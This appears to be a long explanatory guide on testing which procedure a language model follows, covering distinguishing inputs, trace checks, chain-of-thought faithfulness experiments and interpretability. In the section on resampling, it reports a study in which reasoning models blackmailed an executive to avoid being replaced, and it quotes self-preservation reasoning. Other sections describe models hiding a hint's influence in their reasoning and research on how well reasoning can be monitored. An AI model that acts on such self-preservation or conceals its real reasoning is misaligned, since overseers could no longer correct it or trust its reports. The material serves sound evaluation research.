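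Code is less suitable when the steps require judgement. A short program can't easily tell whether a line on a crumpled receipt is a purchase, a refund or a subtotal. The model can classify the lines, one at a time if the receipt is long, and pass the prices to a program that rounds and adds them. The model may still miss a line or misread a price. The program can catch many of these errors by also adding the exact prices, whose sum should match the total on the receipt even though the rounded sum may not.

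## Telling procedures apart by their answers

If the model writes a program, the user can read in it how it rounds. If the model rounds and adds the prices itself, the user has to infer the procedure from the output. The simplest check uses only the answers, so it works with any model:

1. Write each candidate procedure as a small program.
2. Search for inputs on which the programs give different results.
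3. Run the prompt on those inputs many times.
4. Match the model's answers to the programs' answers, and test the match on new inputs.

### Why a perfect score may say nothing

If procedures A and B give the same totals on fifty lists, a model that gets every total right could be using either one, and its answers don't change the odds between them.

A and B rarely give different answers on ordinary lists, because they differ only for a price that ends in .50 after an even number of euros, such as 2.50. If every price is equally common, that is one price in 200. Fifty lists of three contain 150 prices, so the chance that none of them separates A from B is 0.995¹⁵⁰, or about 47%. The chance is higher in a shop where most prices end in .99.

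### Finding distinguishing inputs

Four one-line Python programs are enough for procedures A to D. They take the prices in cents, which avoids small errors in the computer's decimals:

```
def A(cents): return sum((c + 50) // 100 for c in cents)
def B(cents): return sum(round(c / 100) for c in cents)
def C(cents): return (sum(cents) + 50) // 100
def D(cents): return -(-sum(cents) // 100)
```

(The sign `//` divides and rounds down. The two minus signs in D make it round up.)

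A *distinguishing input* is one on which two candidates give different outputs although both fit everything known so far. The definition comes from research on program synthesis, in which software looks for a program that does what a user wants. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (2020) adds that some distinguishing inputs are much more useful than others. A short loop can run the four programs on thousands of lists and keep the most useful ones, such as these two:

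| Prices | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50, 2.50, 2.50, 2.50 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.40, 1.40, 1.40 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Each procedure gives a different pair of answers. The gaps between the answers in the first row also help distinguish an execution slip from a different procedure. If the model follows A but rounds one price down by mistake, it answers 11, which none of the four procedures gives. On the list 2.50, 2.50, 1.40, the same slip gives 6, which is procedure C's answer. Even on the longer list, two such slips give 10, which matches another procedure's answer.

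It helps to describe the whole region of inputs where candidates differ, not just one of them. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) presents a tool that looks for the region where the most candidate programs behave differently, then asks the user a multiple-choice question about what should happen there. For A and B, the region is all prices that end in .50 after an even number of euros. A developer can draw as many new tests from it as she needs, and a user who hasn't thought about halves can decide which answer is right before testing anything.

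### How many runs

Methods for identifying a program from its answers often assume that the same input always gives the same output, as *Neural Program Synthesis with Query* (2022) does. A language model may break this assumption, so one run per input is not enough. Suppose the model uses a rival procedure in a share *q* of runs. Each run misses the rival with probability 1 − *q*, so the chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is:

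(1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Rival's share of runs | Runs that bring the chance of missing it below 5% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If a rival procedure is used in a small share *q* of runs, it takes about 3/*q* runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Ten runs would miss a rival with a 5% share about 60% of the time. If a rival doesn't appear in 59 runs, its share is unlikely to be above 5%, but it could still be more than zero.

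The formula counts only runs on inputs where the rival procedure gives a different answer from the intended one. If the two procedures give the same answer on half the test lists, the developer needs about twice as many runs. Each run should be a new conversation with the same settings the prompt will have in actual use. Under greedy decoding, repeating a prompt adds almost no information, so the developer has to vary the lists and wordings.

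When the rival procedure does appear, it takes many runs to estimate its share accurately. Getting the answer 8 in 6 of 60 runs suggests that the model uses procedure B about 10% of the time, but the true share could easily be anywhere from 4% to 20%.

### What wrong answers reveal

A wrong answer often says more about a procedure than a right one. The classic evidence comes from children's arithmetic. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, argued that pupils who seem careless are often following a wrong procedure accurately. One such procedure, or *bug*, takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. Another borrows ten for a column but forgets to take it from the next one:

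| Problem | Correct | Smaller digit from larger | Borrowing without paying back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 32 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 52 − 38 | 14 | 26 | 24 |

A pupil with either bug gets 58 − 32 right.

Their program broke addition and subtraction into small steps and stored faulty versions of each step alongside the correct one. It then ran the procedure with different faults, alone or together, and recorded which ones reproduced a pupil's answers. For 15300 − 9522, where the right answer is 5778, the faults produced over 20 different wrong answers. For example, taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column gives 14222.

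When a column added up to more than 9, one boy wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other, so he got 3191 for 2975 + 1828. For much of the school year, his teacher thought his answers were random. He had correctly set up 2975 + 1828 from a word problem, but the teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he was bad at word problems too.

A bug that explains the answers so far may still be the wrong one. Brown and colleagues built a game, BUGGY, in which teachers question a simulated pupil. One team started from the example 17 + 5 = 13 and tried two similar sums, 18 + 6 and 43 + 79. They decided that the pupil added the carried digit back into the column it came from. In 17 + 5, 7 + 5 makes 12, then 1 + 2 makes 3, and the 1 in the tens column stays, giving 13. But adding up all the digits (1 + 7 + 5) also gives 13, and it gives the same answers as the team's rule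 on the other two sums. For 21 + 39, the team's rule gives 51, but the simulated pupil answered 15, which is the sum of the digits.

The game exposed the mistake by making teachers predict the pupil's answers to five new problems before it accepted their diagnosis. A developer can test a language model the same way. Once the model's answers suggest that it is running procedure B, the developer should write down B's answers for some new lists, including a few where A gives the same answer, before running the model on them.

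Many wrong answers fit no listed bug. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that programs that diagnose subtraction errors failed with about half of the children they analysed.

### Error patterns in language models

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, applied this method to small language models that add without writing out the steps. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write a number one digit at a time from the left, so they have to choose the first digit of 147 + 255 before they write the others. That digit is 4 only because the carry from 7 + 5 makes the tens carry into the hundreds.

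The researchers proposed that the models look just one column ahead. When finding the first digit of a three-digit sum, the model carries if the tens digits add up to 10 or more and doesn't if they add up to 8 or less. If they add up to 9, the tens digits alone don't determine whether to carry, so the model guesses. A model following this rule would get the first digit of 147 + 293 right every time, and that of 147 + 255 half the time.

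They calculated that the rule would get 97.4% of first digits right, and the models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation assumes that all 19 possible sums of two digits are equally likely. In fact, 9 is the most common sum, produced by 10 of the 100 pairs. With this corrected, the rule's expected score is about 95%, and three of the four scores are above that. Many other procedures would also score in the high nineties.

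The better evidence comes from distinguishing inputs. The researchers wrote five sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carrying. The models did well on the three sets where looking one column ahead is enough, but had trouble with the two where the tens digits add up to 9. One of those two contains sums such as 256 + 142, which involve no carrying. The ordinary school method handles these easily, so the models' trouble with them suggests that they use the proposed rule. The study covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may look further ahead.

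Even a clear error pattern can have two possible explanations. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested eight models before instruction training. Several were nearly perfect at *a* − *b* when *a* was larger, but right less than 5% of the time when *b* was larger. A typical mistake was to leave out the minus sign, as in 3 − 8 = 5. When *b* was larger, OLMo-2-32B gave the correct magnitude for 97% of problems but included the minus sign in only 14%.

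The model may be taking the smaller number from the larger, like the pupils, or it may work out −5 and leave out the sign. The researchers prefer the second explanation because a simple classifier could predict from the hidden states of three models, with at least 99% accuracy, whether the result should be negative. But a model that takes the smaller number from the larger also has to determine which is larger, so this finding fits both explanations. The pattern largely disappears after instruction training, when the same models scored between 88% and 100%.

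### Searching for a program that fits

Brown and colleagues had to write every bug by hand. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, had a language model propose them instead. They studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, the method works like this:

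1. It starts from a program that solves the puzzle correctly.
2. A language model sees this program and the wrong answer, and suggests changes to a few lines that might produce that answer. It makes 15 suggestions.
3. Software runs every changed program and keeps those that reproduce the wrong answer. On all but the smallest grids, up to two cells may differ.

The method found at least one program to explain 49% of the human errors it was applied to. For the two AI models in the study, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the figure was between 51% and 63%, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. A frequent human error matches a program that picks the rightmost shape, which works for the first two of the three examples.

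These figures measure how often the search finds a program that reproduces a known answer. The study does not use that program to predict what the same solver would do with another grid. The search also found a median of two programs for each human error. When run on 148 artificial errors made with known programs, it nearly always found a program that fitted, but that was the program that had produced the error only about two thirds of the time.

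A user can adapt the method to an unexplained total. The model's answer of 4 for the prices 2.50 and 2.50 fits procedure B, but it also fits program A with a small change, dropping the cents. For the prices 1.60 and 1.60, procedure B gives 4 and the changed program A gives 2. Testing each proposed program on a new list like this adds the prediction that the study lacks.

### When two procedures always agree

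If two procedures compute the same function, they give the same answer on every input, so no number of correct answers can show which one a model uses. For example, a model could round all the prices first and then add them, or round each price as it adds it to a running total, and the total would be the same either way.

A user can sometimes get round this by asking for a *by-product*, a second result that depends on the method. All sorting algorithms return the same sorted list, but they differ in how many swaps they make. Bubble Sort swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. *Selection sort* finds the smallest number and swaps it into first place, then does the same for second place, and so on. For the list 3, 2, 1:

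- Bubble Sort goes through 2, 3, 1 and 2, 1, 3 to 1, 2, 3, which takes three swaps.
- Selection sort swaps the 3 and the 1, which takes one swap.

Telling the algorithms apart by their number of swaps, a by-product, requires an input for which those numbers differ. Both algorithms make two swaps on 2, 3, 1, 5, the list in Jojic and colleagues' Bubble Sort prompt. Of the six possible orders of three different numbers, only 3, 2, 1 gives different swap counts. Longer lists distinguish the algorithms more often. With five different numbers, the counts differ for 86 of the 120 orders.

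Jojic and colleagues chose the swap count because they considered it hard to give without running the steps. But a model could get the same count without running Bubble Sort, either by counting the pairs that start out in the wrong order or by running *insertion sort*, which moves each number left past its larger neighbours and makes exactly as many swaps.

The user could tell bubble sort from insertion sort by asking for the list after the third swap when sorting 4, 3, 2, 1. Bubble sort gives 3, 2, 1, 4, and insertion sort gives 2, 3, 4, 1.

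Asking for a by-product can also change which procedure the model runs. A model that would otherwise sort the list another way may run Bubble Sort because the prompt asks about swaps. The test result then applies to the prompt with the request in it, so the user should keep the request there after testing.

### Comparing a trace with a reference run

The fullest by-product is a trace of the whole procedure. To check one, the user adds a line to the reference program that prints the state after each step, asks the model for its steps in the same format, and compares the two line by line. For procedure B and the prices 2.50, 2.50 and 1.40, the reference gives the figures 2, 2 and 1 and the total 5. A model's response could differ in several ways:

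| Rounded figures | Total | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 1 | 7 | The model used procedure A. |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | It slipped on one price or switched rules, then added correctly. |
| 2, 2, 1 | 7 | It added wrongly, or the total came from somewhere else. |

The totals alone would not have shown that the last response follows the rounding rule.

In a long trace, one early mistake can make every later line differ from the reference. It is fairer to restart the reference program from the model's own state after each line and check whether the next step is right, as Sinha and colleagues did with running totals. The comparison should also accept harmless differences, such as a different order of steps when the procedure allows several.

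A trace that matches at every step, on inputs chosen to separate the candidates, is good evidence that the model can carry out the procedure, and it gives an auditor something to check. But the trace is part of the output, and the model may have reached its answer before writing it. Suppose the prompt specifies procedure A and the prices are 3.50, 1.00 and 2.00. A model could add the exact prices in its thinking stage, round 6.50 to 7, and then write 4, 1 and 2 above the total. Every line would match the reference run for A, although the total came from C.

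A distinguishing input makes this substitution harder to hide. With four prices of 2.50, procedure C gives 10, but the rounded figures 3, 3, 3 and 3 add up to 12. When the two procedures are equivalent, no input gives this protection. For example, a model could sort a short list directly and fill in Bubble Sort's intermediate lists afterwards, and the trace would look the same as one that had produced the answer.

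## Testing whether the written steps produced the answer

A model can write a correct trace after it has already reached its answer, so a trace that matches a reference run doesn't show that the steps produced the answer. The answer may also depend on something the steps leave out. Changing a step can show whether the model used it. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) considers questions paired with a mismatched intermediate step. The model gives the solution that follows from the wrong step if it relies on that step, and the solution to the question if it skips it.

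### Dependence and disclosure

Reasoning text, which researchers usually call *chain of thought*, is *faithful* if it reports the computation that produced the answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) distinguishes research on whether the answer depends on the text from research on whether the text reports what influenced the answer.

An answer can depend on the written steps even when they leave out something that influenced the model. Suppose a prompt specifies procedure A for four prices of 2.50, and the user adds "A colleague got 10". The model rounds the prices to 3, 3, 2 and 2 and adds them up to 10. The total depends on the written figures, but the text doesn't disclose that the colleague's total influenced the rounding. The steps can also be accurate without affecting the answer, if the model rounds and adds correctly before writing anything and then writes out the same steps.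 A model can also misdescribe its method, as one did when it claimed to have added two numbers by carrying digits.

### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested in several ways whether a model's answers depended on its written reasoning. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model typically wrote about four sentences of reasoning before each answer.

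In one test, researchers cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. If that answer already matched the one it gave after the full reasoning, the remaining sentences had not changed it. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the answer after the full reasoning differed from the answer without any reasoning more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time.

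If a model gives the same answer when its written steps are cut short, it can reach that answer without the missing steps, but it may still use them when they are there. For example, a model stopped after the first rounded price may be able to add the others without writing them down, yet still read the written figures when it is allowed to finish.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied a similar idea to several families of reasoning models, estimating the probability of each possible answer after every step. The models typically made passing guesses and then settled on one answer with high confidence, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. The later steps did not change that answer's probability. Stopping the reasoning at this "commitment boundary" shortened it by up to 55% with almost no effect on performance.

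### Putting in a mistake

Lanham and colleagues also had another model put a mistake into one sentence and let the original model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the other model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

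According to the paper, the model often picked the closest option in such cases, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. If the model had picked 7.2%, the test would have recorded no change, even though the reasoning had followed the mistake. A test that asks for a total avoids this problem because the model can give any number.

The table shows results for four of the eight sets. The last two columns are based on the paper's summary measure, roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or altered the text.

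| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model depended least on its reasoning where it did well without any. Its reasoning on LogiQA affected many answers but hardly improved accuracy, so a gain in accuracy isn't a good measure of dependence. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the larger model's. In separate tests on addition, reasoning changed fewer answers as the models got larger and the sums got easier. These models are long outdated, but adding up a short price list is easy for any current model, so we should expect its answer to depend little on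 the steps it writes.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) found a similar pattern in three small, openly available models. They took correct answers, altered one step, removed everything after it and made the model continue. When they changed a number or operation in a step of a school arithmetic problem, Gemma-2-9B gave a wrong final answer only 3.9% of the time. On harder arithmetic with several steps, numerical changes led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

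Jia and Mu attribute such differences almost entirely to how difficult the task is for the model, rather than to the type of mistake. But their other results suggest that the type of mistake also matters in arithmetic. When they inserted verbal mistakes, such as a false claim that a wrong answer was correct, the error rate was only about 19–24% on three computational tasks that included the harder arithmetic.

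A model that doesn't follow a mistake in a written step may have ignored the step, or it may have read the step and corrected it. Jia and Mu used another language model to distinguish these cases, but the share of these responses that it classified as ignoring the step ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they instructed it. The low error rate on school arithmetic therefore doesn't show that the model never reads its written steps.

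A change in the answer after a written step is edited can also be misleading. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave small Qwen3 models puzzles that required looking up two to six linked facts about invented words. For the 4-billion-parameter model, editing a written step produced the predicted new answer 88.2% of the time. When they instead left the text alone and replaced the network's internal values at that step with values from a run with a different step, the model gave the predicted answer only 76.9% of the time.

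They conclude that editing text overstates how much the answer normally depends on it, especially in easy puzzles. The gap was about 20 percentage points in puzzles with two facts and 7 in puzzles with six. However, their internal method may miss some dependence. When they used it to replace a fact that the model needed from the prompt itself, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time.

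Deleting a step is a weaker test than changing it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that removing any one step changed the answer to fewer than 2% of 486 medical questions. But the other steps may have contained the same information, or the model may have worked out the missing step again. If the line "2.50 becomes 3" is deleted, the model can still round 2.50 itself. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) partly deals with this by changing the numbers in a step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers changed too, so that the model can't copy the correct figure from them.

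### Filler and paraphrase

Reasoning text might help only because it gives the model more time to compute. Each additional token gives the network another pass through its layers, whatever the token is. To test this, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, some as long as the longest reasoning for the question. If the dots had improved accuracy, the model would have been doing useful computation that it didn't write down. The dots did not improve accuracy, and on some tasks it fell slightly.

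This result may not hold for other models. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, discusses later work on filler tokens and concludes that extra tokens can help regardless of their meaning.

The model may also encode information in its choice of words or punctuation that a human reader would miss. To test this, Lanham and colleagues had a model paraphrase the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, then let the original model continue. Accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit of the reasoning probably came from its meaning rather than its exact wording.

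*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) suggests testing the same question with no trace, the model's own trace, a correct trace from elsewhere, a trace with a small error, and an irrelevant trace of the same length. If the correct traces help and the irrelevant one doesn't, the content matters. If the small error also changes the answer in the expected way, the model is using that detail.

### Resampling a step

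An edited step has the disadvantage that the model might never have written it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, had the model write the alternatives itself:

1. Keep the reasoning up to a certain sentence.
2. Let the model write that sentence and everything after it again, 100 times.
3. Compare the outcomes when the new sentence says something different with the outcomes when the original sentence stays.

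All the runs have the same text up to that point, so any differences must come from what the model writes next. If the answer were already fixed by then, the new sentences would have little effect on it.

One study used a fictional scenario in which a company plans to replace an AI system, and the system discovers an executive's affair. It examined responses in which four reasoning models tried to blackmail the executive. The reasoning sometimes included sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", but these had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had a larger effect. A reason that appears in the text may therefore have little effect on the outcome.

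An idea can also return later in the text after the model replaces the sentence that first expressed it, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed out. For the idea of self-preservation, this took about one to four attempts.

They then compared resampled sentences with artificial edits. Sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns had little effect on blackmail when the researchers wrote them by hand or copied them from another response. When the model produced such sentences itself, they had much larger effects and in some cases stopped the blackmail entirely. Artificial edits can therefore understate how much an answer depends on the written steps, at least in decisions of this kind. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that edits overstated this dependence in lookup puzzles, so we can't assume that an edit will be wrong in a particular direction.

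Resampling also keeps researchers from mistaking a conclusion for a cause. In an experiment on job applications, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, but it had almost no effect because the earlier text had already led to that decision. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since testing ten sentences this way takes 1,000 continuations.

### Planting a hint

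Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the prompt. If the hint changes the answer, they can check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues tested whether a model's written steps produced its answer in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using solved examples that favoured a certain answer. According to Lanham and colleagues, the model's answers followed this bias, but its reasoning gave other explanations. Chen and colleagues tested newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Jia and Mu report that the reasoning models in that study acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

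*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) plants the hint inside the reasoning text instead. One hint tells the model to leave Einstein out of an answer because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name. The researchers then check whether the model reports that the hint affected its answer. They found that the planted reasoning changed the models' answers, but the models didn't report its influence.

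Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may still have helped produce the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model exam questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they took a response that gave the suggested answer without mentioning the hint, and copied parts of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint.

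The more of this reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the suggested answer, even though it had never seen the hint. The increase was usually gradual, which suggests that the hint had influenced many small decisions, such as which facts to mention and when to reconsider. Across all the responses, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. The answer therefore did depend on the written reasoning, but the hint's influence on that reasoning was not stated in it.

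*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) likewise argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It takes responses that failed the hint test and replaces their reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the paper counts the reasoning as faithful. A changed answer shows only that the answer depended on the text. An auditor who wants to know why two prices went down would still not learn about the colleague's total.

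A response that mentions the hint reveals only one influence on the answer, and there may be others. Hints also usually don't change the answer (over 80% of the time in earlier work that Macar and colleagues cite), so these tests cover a minority of responses.

### When the model needs the text

The best argument for trusting reasoning text is that models can't do some tasks without it. A network computes each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers. It can send a result back to the first layer only by writing a token, which then becomes part of its input. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write intermediate results in the text.

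In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned this argument into a measure called *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest calculation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. They computed upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. A model has to write out intermediate steps for any calculation that exceeds its limit, but may or may not do so for a shorter one.

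The argument depends on the shortest way to get the answer, which may not be the procedure in the prompt. Adding eight prices one at a time takes seven additions in a row, but a network could add them in three rounds by summing pairs, then pairs of those results, then the last two. It could also round all eight prices at once. So the argument gives little reason to trust the written steps for a short receipt. It is much stronger for a long procedure in which each step depends on the previous one and there is no shortcut.

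Even when a model needs the written steps to reach its answer, they may not disclose everything that influenced it. In a long calculation, the model could use the written figures at every step and still make a choice influenced by an unmentioned hint.

The limit also differs between models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that better text prediction in the first stage of training and some changes in network design improved models' ability to reason without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. They expect reasoning text to become harder to monitor as models improve, though they describe their measures as imperfect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported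 that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A user can get some idea of whether the written steps are necessary by turning thinking off and asking for only the total. If the model still adds up receipts of the same length correctly, it can do the task without written steps. If it usually fails without them and succeeds with them, the steps are probably contributing to the answer.

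### Changing a 3 to a 4

For four prices of 2.50, procedure A gives the rounded figures 3, 3, 3 and 3 and the total 12. To test whether the total depends on these figures, a developer can do the following:

1. Save a response with the correct figures and remove everything after them. Check that the total doesn't appear earlier in the text, including in the thinking stage.
2. Change the second 3 to 4.
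3. Have the model continue from there 50 times.
4. Do the same with the unaltered figures for comparison.

If the model adds the written figures, the total should rise by 1:

| Total after the change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 13 | The model added the written figures. |
| 12, with no comment | It got the total another way, or read the 4 as 3. |
| 12, after pointing out the mistake | It checked the figure against the price. |
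| 10 | It added the exact prices, as in procedure C. |

If the total is 13 in 45 of the 50 altered runs and in none of the unaltered ones, that is good evidence that the model usually adds the written figures. The developer could then change a different 3 to 2 and see whether the total falls to 11. The choice of list matters here too, because with 2.50, 1.40, 1.40 and 1.40, changing the 3 to 4 would raise procedure A's total from 6 to 7, which is also procedure C's answer.

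A total of 12 is harder to interpret. The 4 contradicts both the price and the rounding rule, so a careful model may correct it even if it normally relies on the written figures. Resampling avoids the contradiction. The developer could remove the rule about halves, use the list 2.50, 1.40, 1.40, 1.40, and let the model write the first rounded figure many times. If it writes 3 in some runs and 2 in others, the totals should be 6 and 5. The model would have written both figures itself, but the prompt would differ from the one the developer plans to use. This won't work if the model always rounds 2.50 to 3.

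These tests also require the model to continue from a partial response. Developers can do this with openly available models, but not with Anthropic's recent models, which reject prefilled responses. A developer could instead paste the altered figures into a new message and ask for the total. Jia and Mu avoided this method because the model can recompute the answer from the original question.

A total of 13 confirms only that the addition used the written figures. It doesn't show how the model got each 3, which could come from rounding halves up or from rounding every price up. To guarantee only that the total depends on the figures, it is easier to have a program add them.

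## Looking inside the network for the procedure

A model's answers and written steps don't always show which procedure it uses, for example whether it rounds all the prices first or keeps a running total of rounded prices. The remaining evidence is in the network's hidden states. If the model keeps a running total for the prices 2.50, 2.50 and 1.40, something in the hidden states at the second price should represent 6 (3 + 3).

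Finding a 6 there doesn't prove that the network uses it. Researchers test this by changing the value and checking whether the answer changes as it would under the procedure.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* gives an exact meaning to the claim that a network runs a certain procedure. Researchers write the procedure as a set of variables, each depending on earlier ones, and match every variable to a part of the network. The claim holds if changing a variable always affects the procedure's output in the same way as changing the matching part affects the network's output. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this to the view that a causal explanation should show what would have happened if things had been different.

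The standard test is an *interchange intervention*, which uses a *base* input and a *source* input. Researchers run the network on the source and copy the activations that supposedly hold the variable. They then run the network on the base, replace the corresponding activations with the copied ones and let the run continue. Unlike inserting a task vector, which changes the task a model performs, this swap changes one value in the middle of a task.

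Suppose the task is to decide whether a price lies between two limits. One procedure uses two variables, whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, and answers "Yes" if both are true. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) give a pair of inputs that works well as an example. The last column shows what should happen when the first variable comes from the source:

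| | Base: is 1.50 between 2.50 and 7.50? | Source: is 9.50 between 3.50 and 8.50? | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the lower limit | False | True | True |
| Below the upper limit | True | False | True |
| Answer | No | No | Yes |

Both original answers are "No", so a network that answers "Yes" after the swap has not simply copied one of them.

A second procedure finds the mid-point between the limits and answers "Yes" if the price is no further from it than half the width of the range. It agrees with the first procedure on every input, so no ordinary test could tell them apart. But it predicts a different result when the researchers swap intermediate values. With the source's mid-point of 6.00 in place of 5.00, the price of 1.50 is 4.50 away, which is still more than half the width, 2.50. The other intermediate values are the same for both inputs, so the answer stays "No"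 whichever value the researchers swap.

Researchers repeat the test on many pairs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the procedure predicts.

### Boundary checks in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied this test to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA with extra training to follow instructions. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item's price fell within a given range, such as $1.30 to $8.55. It answered correctly 85% of the time.

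A variable may be spread over many neurons, so the researchers had to search for the part to swap:

1. They chose a layer and a token and took the hidden state there, which has 4,096 numbers.
2. They rotated it, which expresses the same information in new coordinates.
3. They swapped some of the coordinates between base and source, rotated the result back and let the run continue.
4. Using 20,000 training examples, they adjusted the rotation and the number of coordinates so that the output matched the procedure's prediction as often as possible. Alpaca's own parameters stayed fixed.
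5. They measured the accuracy on 1,000 new examples.

They compared four procedures, all of which solve the task perfectly. The last column gives the approximate accuracy with a random rotation:

| Procedure | Variables matched to the network | Best accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both limits | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
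| Mid-point | The mid-point of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Whole range | The two limits as a single value | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first two procedures clearly fit better. They are compatible, because the second contains the first one's variable and adds another. Alpaca therefore seems to check the price against each limit and then combine the results.

The match also held under new conditions. A rotation trained on the range 5.49 to 8.49 worked equally well on the range 2.51 to 5.51. Accuracy was still 0.83 when the researchers put irrelevant sentences such as "Koalas start each day with a long nap" before the prompt, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". Accuracy was 0.71 on prices that Alpaca got wrong. The researchers take this as a sign that Alpaca used the same checks on those prices and narrowly missed the right answer.

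The study acknowledges several limits. The researchers could test only the procedures they thought of. Their search might also miss a variable that the network represents in a more complicated way, so a low score doesn't prove that a procedure is absent. Even a perfect score would show that a procedure is one correct description of the network, and there may be others. The task is also very simple, because the researchers struggled to find multi-step problems that models of this size could solve.

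### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate steps without starting from a list of procedures. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons with 30 million *features*, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or numbers that end in 9. For each prompt, they traced how the features affected one another and the answer, then checked the results by changing features in the original model.

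Claude completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". It had therefore used the state to find the capital. The researchers also found a "shortcut" alongside this two-step reasoning, so one answer can depend on two procedures running at once.

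Addition also involves more than one path. For 36 + 59, the main ones were:

- *Size.* Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- *Last digit.* Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model has memorised such single-digit sums, as many people have.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

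When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But they found the same features active when it gave the answer in that conversation. They suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add by a separate process. If a user asks for an explanation afterwards, the model may therefore describe the school method regardless of what the network did.

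A further experiment tested the last-digit path in citations to the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active when Claude completes a citation to that volume. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. This confirms that the feature affects the last digit, but it doesn't rule out carrying, because both sums carry a 1.

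Swapping in 1 + 1 at this step of the original sum would distinguish the two accounts. The network would answer 82 if it carried from this step, since there would be nothing to carry, and 92 if it estimated the sum's size separately.

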